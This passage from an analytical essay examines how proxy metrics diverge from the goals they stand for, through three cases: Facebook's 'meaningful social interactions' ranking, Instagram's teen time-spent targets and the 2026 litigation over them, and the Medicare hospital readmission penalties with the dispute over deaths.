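A component called "downstream MSI" also raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore reach someone's feed because people they had never met were likely to react to it.

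In 2019, a data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit, which made some harmful posts hard to push down. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached as much as a billion. Facebook's penalty for a bad post could halve its score, which would still leave a post with a billion points at the top of the feed.

### What researchers, publishers and parties noticed

The change did some of what Facebook intended. One memo found that content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and that users considered it more meaningful. But repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That November, an internal analysis found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular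 publishers and domains. The analysis warned that some publishers would profit from this "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing political misinformation, toxic content, low-quality news and false health claims. Angry reactions were rare overall, with a 2020 document counting 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to coverage that singled out anger, because engineers had to choose a weight for all the new emojis. The formula did weight them equally, but this meant that when users clicked "angry" on things they disliked, as Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged them to do, their clicks counted as a reason to show people more of the same.

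Publishers noticed as well. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company had trouble getting readers for its articles on animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year.

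The political parties' accounts are harder to dismiss, because the parties were admitting to their own conduct. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own impressions, and the researchers did not compare these parties with any unaffected by the change. But the accounts fit an outside report from 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), which found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

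### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for political and health information slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

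Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. By her account, he was open to testing the idea, but the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was therefore using MSI to judge a change meant to correct MSI's flaws. If MSI counted angry arguments as meaningful contact, any change that removed them would appear to reduce meaningful contact.

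The emoji weights took longer to change. Facebook cut every reaction from five points to four in 2018. From July 2019, staff proposed lower weights for the reactions that were most common on toxic posts, but managers declined to treat emotions differently. One employee made a reasonable case for anger, pointing out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. In 2020, after research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points. That September, it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. A planning document from July shows that staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

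Merrill and Oremus report internal findings that, after this fix, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests of a feed that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

Facebook rejected the charge that it ignored its own research. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than the problem. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Another spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. These are fair points about motive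 and polarisation in general, but in these replies Facebook did not dispute the weights or the reason Stepanov recorded for the 2020 refusal.

### Engagement compared with what users say they want

Facebook's documents cover only what the company chose to study. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) is an outside audit of Twitter, now X, that tested the link between what users want and what they engage with. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet.

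In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, said how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's choices and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

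| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

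Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants only slightly preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those a chronological list would have shown them. Engagement was thus a weak proxy for what these users wanted in general, and a misleading one for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, this selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the selection dropped tweets by the other side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about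 as common. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side. Asking users what they want can reveal wishes that engagement misses, but those wishes may not account for a feed's effects on other people.

The audit has limits as evidence about Facebook. It covers another platform at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It used a pool of twenty tweets, far fewer than a platform can choose from. It also did not measure whether a tweet brought anyone closer to a friend.

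### Field experiments with other signals

Several later experiments changed people's actual feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. A browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, including three with unchanged feeds, and 1,256 people completed it.

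On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group did. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, though not in the survey afterwards. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, but a study of this size could have missed a small effect.

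*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, political posts that challenged party stereotypes, or political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

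Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by about 12, while time on X rose by about 19. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best available trade-off between its business and the public good.

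The researchers found no significant effect on most of the ten main outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.04 SD. Most of this decline came from the added news and stereotype-challenging posts, which brought in material from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage had the best overall result, because it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in users' experience. The extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted in response to the new ranking.

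The simplest alternative to ranking posts by engagement is ranking them by time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 active users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made some of their political views more conservative. Switching other users from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not have the reverse effect. Neither switch significantly affected well-being or hostility between parties. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Replacing a proxy may therefore not undo its effects if people have already changed their habits in response to it.

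Meta has begun to train part of its ranking on what users say. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks people how well a short video they just watched matches their interests. When the company's older rules classified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

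This is good evidence that asking people can improve on guessing from their behaviour without reducing engagement. But the survey asks about interests, which are closer to relevant content, the goal Zuckerberg replaced in 2018, than to contact with friends. Meta also counts user retention among the main signs of the model's success. In *Retentive Relevance*, other Meta researchers (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) ask users whether they intend to return to the platform, which is again a question about the company's goal.

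### The link that lost most

The most value was probably lost at the first link, where a weighted count of interactions stood in for contact with friends. The count ignored the content and tone of what people said to each other and gave little weight to who they were. Ranking software and publishers then exploited those gaps. The best evidence that much of the loss happened there comes from September 2020, when Facebook lowered the weight on the angry reaction, among other changes to the formula, and harmful content fell without a drop in activity. Later links mattered mainly because they kept the flaw in place, as when Zuckerberg would not accept a fix that lowered MSI.

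The evidence that the formula rewarded divisive posts is strong, since internal analyses, the company's own tests and the accounts of publishers and political parties all agree. The evidence on friendship is much weaker, as Hagey and Horwitz, Merrill and Oremus, and Metz report no measurement of whether people felt closer to their friends, or were in touch with them more often, after the change. The size of the loss in the value Facebook set out to serve is therefore unknown.

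## Instagram's goals for teenagers' time

Facebook's documents show how a metric shaped people's feeds but contain little about whether users got what they came for. Three trials of Meta in 2026 provided some of that information for Instagram, because lawyers produced the company's internal targets for teenagers' time and its surveys of teenagers. The evidence varies in strength. An exhibit proves that someone at Meta wrote something, and testimony is one person's account under oath. The lawyers' other claims remain allegations unless a jury or judge accepted them, and Meta settled the largest case before either could do so.

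### From revenue down to the app

In 2024 "substantially all" of Meta's revenue came from marketers advertising on Facebook and Instagram. To keep that revenue, Meta has to maintain or increase the number of users and their engagement, according to *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in June in a lawsuit by 29 states. The states argued that Meta wanted teenage users partly because advertising revenue typically rises as users grow up. One exhibit describes a strategy of showing teenagers fewer advertisements in Reels, Instagram's short videos, to increase their engagement and "maximize long-term revenue growth".

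The order also cites company goals that included a 12% increase in time spent and described American teenagers as "key". An internal email from 2016 gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. The states presented that email in court when their case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August.

Meta denied that it designed its apps around such goals. In 2021 a US senator asked Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, whether its business model was to have more people looking at its services for longer, and she replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". The denial and the exhibits could both be accurate, because a company can set a goal for time spent without telling any designer to make an app hard to put down. The goal would then have to influence design decisions in some other way, and a former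 employee described one such way to the Oakland jury.

### The "Take a Break" reminder

Instagram's "Take a Break" feature prompts users to pause for ten minutes once a session passes a set length. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, had to measure how many teenagers used it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his testimony that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the tool on and then taken a break. A later review put the figure at 0.2%, which Volichenko called a drop in the ocean.

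Users had to find the reminder setting and turn it on. Somebody proposed making it the default, so that teenagers who disliked the reminder would have to turn it off. Volichenko testified that Instagram considered this and refused because the trade-off to core metrics was not desirable. People feared large declines, which several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors, including why they were "tanking the numbers".

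An example with invented figures shows why the default mattered so much. If 0.2% of teenagers use the reminder and each halves their time on the app, teenagers' total time falls by 0.1%, too little for executives to notice. If the reminder is on by default and half of teenagers keep it, each cutting their time by a tenth, the total falls by 5%. Because a reminder works by shortening sessions, a more effective one looks worse to anyone judged by time spent.

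Low take-up could also mean that teenagers did not want to be interrupted. In a 2023 Instagram presentation cited in the order, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media, far more than the 0.2% who used the tool, but some of them may still dislike reminders. A reasonable way to find out is to turn the tool on by default, let teenagers switch it off, and ask them later whether they were glad of it. The fall in minutes alone would not show whether they valued or regretted the time they gave up.

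The people who made this decision had the relevant information. The wellbeing team had measured the problem and there was a remedy to consider, but they decided based on its expected effect on the KPI. Zuckerberg reasoned similarly in 2020 when he refused to extend a fix to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric. However, the account of Instagram's decision comes from one former employee, and the trial ended within days of his testimony.

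The tool may have helped Meta's public image even though hardly anyone used it. In an internal document that the judge cites, an employee suggested that products such as Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". The states called the time-restriction tools a public relations stunt. The judge wrote that Meta's own documents supported that theory, but she was deciding only whether the claim should go to trial. An ineffective tool can begin as a sincere attempt to help, but its existence can still become a proxy for protection, because parents and politicians can easily see that a safety feature exists and can seldom find out how many teenagers use it.

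### Counting bad posts and counting bad weeks

Arturo Béjar, the states' first witness, was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram on wellbeing from 2019 to 2021. He testified that Meta consistently put profit before safety and that its designers focused on how often and how long people used its products. He also told the court that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

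Béjar favoured a different measure, asking users what had happened to them. The states showed the court an internal 2021 survey that asked 13- to 15-year-olds about a single week on the platform.

| Experience in one week | Share of 13- to 15-year-olds |
|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 27% |
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent content | 12.8% |
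| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% |

In an email to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, Béjar described a gap between the harm users reported in his research and the "prevalence" Meta reported. Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. Both figures can be accurate and still give very different impressions. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 posts break the rules and each teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. Prevalence is then only 0.05%, but if the bad posts are spread at random, 39% of teenagers see at least one every week.

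Prevalence also omits harm from posts that break no rule. A teenager can feel inadequate after looking at fifty photographs of athletic bodies, even if each one follows the rules. The agreement that later ended the Oakland case calls this kind of material "Sensitive Aggregate Content" and includes posts about diet, fitness and physique in the category, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

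The survey is closer to the value than either prevalence or time spent, but it relies on what young teenagers remember and how they interpret it. Many of them would have witnessed bullying at school that week too, and a bad experience does not necessarily cause lasting harm. The percentages also do not measure what teenagers gained from the app, such as contact with friends.

From a separate survey of how teenagers felt after using the apps, the states cited the one in five who felt worse, and Meta cited the 41% who felt positive. An average of those answers would probably favour Meta and hide the teenagers who felt worse.

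Béjar also told the court that Meta "is incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". He evidently believed that the company could have lowered these percentages if it had made them a target. He said he took his concerns to Meta's leadership because a change in how the company dealt with harm "had to come from Mark himself".

### Meta's case, and what retention measures

In Oakland, Meta's lawyers accepted that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between adolescents' social media use and lower wellbeing. They also pointed to the time-management tools Meta introduced in 2018 and to Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024 with default protections for under-18s.

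In individual cases, it is hard to establish whether an app caused someone's distress. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The companies replied that her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Teenagers may also turn to their phones because they are unhappy, in which case heavy use and distress would go together even if the app had caused none of the distress.

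Internal research is also easy to misread. Employees who wrote that users were "addicted" were not diagnosing them, and Meta noted that neither of the two main manuals of mental disorders lists social media addiction. It also argued that the beliefs of some employees do not establish what its executives knew. A large company that lets its staff speak frankly will accumulate alarming remarks. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Meta's public denials did not refer to a diagnosis, so a jury could reasonably take them to mean that the apps were not designed to cause compulsive use. She also cited emails about problematic use sent to Zuckerberg.

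Zuckerberg made the most general argument in Los Angeles when he asked, if people felt they were having a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" Teenagers have plenty of other apps, and they know more about their own lives than a regulator does, so a company that made them miserable should eventually lose them. Instagram's research partly supports him. According to the 2023 presentation, teenagers who said that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Retention, the share of users who stay, therefore reflects some harm, and Meta has a commercial reason to reduce that harm.

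But a doubled rate of leaving can still be low, and the people who stay may use the app a lot. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 800 use Instagram for one hour a day and 200 struggle to stop and use it for three hours. Over a year, 5% of the first group and 10.5% of the second delete it. Now suppose effective limits halved the second group's time and made them no more likely to leave than the first group.

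| After one year | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in the first group who stay | 760 | 760 |
| Teenagers in the second group who stay | 179 | 190 |
| Total users | 939 | 950 |
| Total hours a day | 1,297 | 1,045 |

The limits keep eleven more users but reduce total time by 19%. A team would adopt them if it were judged by retention, but not if it were judged by time spent. Zuckerberg's question is about whether people stay, but the goals in the exhibits were about how much time they spend.

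Retention can also be high for reasons other than value. An internal document defined problematic use as a reported lack of control that people perceive as harming their lives. In a deposition, a lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether Meta knew this was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, and he answered yes. Those users keep using a product they believe is bad for them. Teenagers may also stay because they would lose touch with their friends if they left alone.

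According to a Meta memo shown in Los Angeles, 11-year-old users were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's own rules exclude anyone under 13. These children may have enjoyed Instagram more, but a strong habit would produce the same figure, so high retention doesn't show that the app served them well.

Zuckerberg's assumption is most plausible when people can recognise a bad experience, trace it to the app and leave easily. A rude message from a stranger may meet all three conditions. Losing sleep or slowly growing discouraged about one's looks is harder to trace to the app, and teenagers who do make the connection may still find it hard to stop using it.

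### Two verdicts and a settlement

Juries reached verdicts in two of the three cases. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. That case centred on the failure to protect young users from child predators, so it has little bearing on time spent. In August a judge there ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to limit accounts of people under 18 to 90 hours a month.

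The Los Angeles jury decided a question closer to the time-spent goals. On 25 March it found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their services and awarded Kaley $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, not the only cause. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The verdict concerns one person and does not show how often Instagram harms teenagers.

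The Oakland trial opened on 18 August, with four states going first on behalf of the 29. The eight jurors were to give only an advisory verdict, and Gonzalez Rogers would decide liability and any remedy. She had ruled in June that the states' main claims involved factual disputes that required a trial. Meta settled in the second week, soon after Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, began testifying and before Zuckerberg appeared. The court will therefore not rule on the 2016 email or on what Volichenko and Béjar said.

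On 26 August, Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a consent judgment, a binding order agreed by both sides. Meta denied liability and agreed to pay the participating states up to about $17.2 billion over ten years, though about $5 billion of that depends on its rivals accepting similar obligations. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts can continue, as JURIST explains in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

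The judgment also removes some default settings from the control of managers who are responsible for core metrics. By late December 2026, Meta must interrupt teenagers by default after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. By late February 2027, it must also block their access overnight and impose a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can relax. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

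*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) calls the arrangement "a 10-year experiment", though the time limits last only five years unless competitors adopt them too. The arrangement replaces a target for increasing teenagers' time on the apps with a limit on that time, but the limit is also a proxy. It counts two hours of friends' photographs the same as two hours of strangers' videos. Time spent messaging does not count towards the limit, which protects some of the contact with friends that people want from social media. Videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count either, and PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards them. Teenagers could then spend as long on its apps as before while their counted time fell.

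## Hospital readmission penalties in the United States

In the two social media cases a company chose its own proxies, but here a government wrote them into law. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010 as part of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Since October 2012 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has paid hospitals less if too many of their patients are readmitted.

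The programme replaced a bad incentive. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) explains that about one Medicare admission in five led to another within 30 days, and that hospitals earned money from these readmissions. A hospital that sent people home without explaining their medicines could collect a second payment when they returned.

### From recovery to a 30-day count

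A patient admitted with heart failure wants to survive, breathe comfortably and manage at home. The programme's stated aim is narrower. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, it encourages hospitals to communicate better and coordinate care to reduce "avoidable readmissions". At this step, the goal no longer covers a patient who stays at home but never regains the strength to climb the stairs.

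Deciding whether a readmission was avoidable takes judgement, and bills do not record it, so CMS counts nearly all unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge and none after that. They count whatever the diagnosis and whichever acute care hospital admits the patient. Someone who returns because nobody explained their tablets counts the same as someone hit by a car three weeks after discharge.

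The most serious omission from the readmission measures is death. The measures cover patients who left hospital alive, and a patient who dies at home the next day cannot be readmitted. Suppose two hospitals each discharge 100 patients. If 20 are readmitted to the first and 6 others die at home, while 18 are readmitted to the second and 10 others die at home, the second hospital has the better readmission rate even though more of its patients died.

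Including deaths in a readmission measure can change how hospitals compare. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* examined 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals. Adding deaths in hospital to a measure of readmissions within seven days made the estimated variance between hospitals four times as large. This suggests that readmissions alone miss much of the difference between hospitals, although the study counted deaths during the first stay, not deaths at home.

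Readmission counts also miss returning patients whom Medicare classes as outpatients under observation, even if they spend the night in a hospital bed. *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2021), an editorial, warns that hospitals' intentional and growing use of observation may have made the programme look more effective than it was.

### How CMS calculates the ratio and the penalty

CMS scores six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. For each one it calculates an excess readmission ratio:

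predicted readmissions ÷ expected readmissions

The expected number is how many of the hospital's patients would return if an average hospital had treated them. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk from age and other illnesses, and CMS adds up the risks. The predicted number is the same sum with an estimate of the hospital's own effect included. MedPAC (2018), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, points out that this is not the number of patients who actually came back. The model pulls the results of hospitals with few patients towards the average, because a handful of returns may be bad luck. This protects small hospitals from penalties due to chance, but it also hides some of the harm done by bad ones.

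Other information is lost at this link too. The model includes the diagnoses a hospital wrote on its bills, but not whether the patient can afford medicine or has anyone at home to help. The ratio also compares hospitals with one another, so if every hospital halved its readmissions, the ratios would stay the same.

The next step turns the ratios into money. The regulation, published by FindLaw, multiplies four factors for each condition:

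base payment per stay × number of stays × (hospital's ratio − peer group's median ratio) × neutrality modifier

The base payment is the fixed price Medicare pays for a stay with that diagnosis. The peer group consists of hospitals with a similar share of poor patients, and the neutrality modifier keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would be without peer groups. CMS adds up the results for the conditions on which the hospital is worse than its peers' median, then divides the total by the base payments for all the hospital's Medicare stays to get the percentage cut, which is capped at 3%.

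### One hospital's penalty

A hypothetical hospital received $40 million in base payments over the two years that CMS assesses. It treated too few patients with the other three conditions for CMS to score it on them.

| Condition | Stays | Base payment per stay | Hospital's ratio | Peer median | Payments for excess readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 400 | $7,000 | 1.08 | 1.00 | $224,000 |
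| Pneumonia | 500 | $7,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 | $0 |
| COPD | 200 | $6,000 | 1.02 | 1.01 | $12,000 |

The total is $236,000. Multiplying it by a neutrality modifier of 0.95 gives $224,200, which is 0.56% of $40 million. CMS then pays 0.56% less for every stay in the following penalty year, including stays for broken hips. If base payments are $20 million that year, the hospital loses $112,100, and its good results for pneumonia do not offset any of that loss.

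Each extra readmission can cost a hospital several times the price of the original stay. If an average hospital would see 20% of these heart failure patients return, the expected number is 80 and the predicted number is 86.4. The 6.4 extra readmissions add $224,000 to the penalty before the modifier, or $35,000 each, which is five times the price of the original stay. This multiple is one divided by the readmission rate, so the penalty per extra readmission is higher when readmissions are rarer. For a procedure after which only 5% of patients return, each extra readmission would cost twenty times the price of the stay.

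HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the current rules by an association of hospital finance staff, reports CMS's estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals, or 83%, will lose money this year. The average loss is 0.48% of their payments. A hospital can be penalized for exceeding the median on just one condition. If it had an independent 50% chance of exceeding the median on each of six conditions, it would escape a penalty less than 2% of the time. A penalty is therefore weak evidence that a hospital is unusually bad, and the penalty percentage does not show which patients the hospital failed.

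Hospitals also learn the result late. Stays between July 2026 and June 2028 will determine payments for the year that starts in October 2029. Hospitals can ask CMS to correct its arithmetic but not the bills it used, and the regulation rules out administrative or judicial review of the method.

### How hospitals responded

*Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions Using Limited Structured Electronic Health Record*, published in 2026, describes how the penalties turned reducing readmissions from a goal for improving care into an urgent financial and operational mandate for administrators. In the last step, managers turn that mandate into targets for wards and discharge staff.

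Many of the steps hospitals took would help patients. According to *Utilization of transitional care management services and 30-day readmission*, they set up teams to coordinate discharge, visited people at home and arranged follow-up appointments. Earlier studies had linked those appointments to fewer deaths as well as fewer readmissions. Medicare also pays doctors more if they contact a patient within 48 hours of discharge and see them within two weeks.

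But a manager can also meet a readmissions target by putting returning patients under observation, treating them in the emergency department and sending them home, or discouraging them from coming back. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* notes that readmissions to a different hospital rose after the programme began, and suggests discouragement as one possible reason. The original hospital gains nothing under the formula when patients go elsewhere, because CMS counts readmissions to any hospital. Patients may be worse off, since earlier research linked such readmissions to longer stays and more deaths in hospital.

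### How far readmissions fell

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million hospital stays among people in traditional Medicare, which pays hospitals directly rather than through private insurers. The table gives the paper's raw rates for 2006 and 2014.

| Outcome | Heart attack | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
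|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 18.9% → 16.0% | 23.0% → 21.4% | 17.4% → 16.5% |
| Death in hospital | 10.4% → 9.7% | 4.3% → 3.5% | 5.3% → 4.0% |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 7.4% → 7.0% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 7.6% → 8.6% |

Readmission rates, adjusted for patients' risk, were flat until the programme was announced in spring 2010 and then fell. For heart failure, they fell by 0.085 percentage points a month until the penalties started in October 2012, and by 0.022 points a month afterwards. Hospitals therefore seem to have responded mostly to the prospect of penalties.

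Changes in paperwork explain part of the fall in risk-adjusted readmission rates. Around the start of 2011, Medicare began accepting up to 24 additional diagnoses on each bill instead of 8, so the same patients looked sicker. Suppose 20 of a hospital's patients return both before and after the change, but the longer lists of diagnoses raise the expected number from 20 to 21. The hospital's risk-adjusted rate falls by about 5%, although its patients are no better off.

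Ody, Msall and colleagues found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (2019) that accounting for this change cut the estimated decline by 48%. They also noticed that earlier studies had compared the programme's patients with groups whose readmission rates started lower and had less room to fall. After adjusting for that, they could not distinguish the decline from those in two control groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the health system by about half as much as people had thought. A University of Michigan team attributed 63% of the reported reduction to how hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*.

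However, coding cannot explain the fall in raw readmission rates, which do not depend on the recorded diagnoses. MedPAC found that raw rates fell faster for the conditions in the programme than for others, by a statistically significant margin. Some of the reduction was probably real, though greater use of observation stays would also lower the raw rate.

### The dispute over deaths

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack or pneumonia in four 30-month periods, two before the program's announcement and two after. They weighted the patients to make the periods comparable, then measured how much the rate of death within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next.

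| Change in death rate, percentage points | Between the two earlier periods | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Deaths after heart failure were already rising, but they rose faster once the programme existed. The increases for heart failure and pneumonia came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted. If the programme caused them, this would be a case of the surrogate paradox, in which the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, put the possible toll at 10,000 additional deaths over five years, but said more research was needed to establish whether the programme was responsible, in remarks reproduced in NATAP's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018).

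Khera and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same Medicare records. They estimated a risk-adjusted death rate for each month and tested whether its trend changed direction when the penalties were announced or when they began. They found no significant change in deaths after discharge for any of the three conditions. Deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the announcement. MedPAC found no link with mortality either. Gupta and colleagues had found more deaths among heart failure patients, but they used a registry of hospitals that volunteered their data. Khera and colleagues considered that registry unrepresentative.

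For heart failure, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimated that the monthly trend steepened by 0.006 points after the announcement (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015). Over the next 30 months, that would put the average death rate about 0.09 points above the old trend (interval −0.03 to 0.23). Wadhera and colleagues found a statistically significant increase of 0.22 points on the comparable measure. That is just inside the range from Khera and colleagues, whose result therefore does not rule out an increase of that size.

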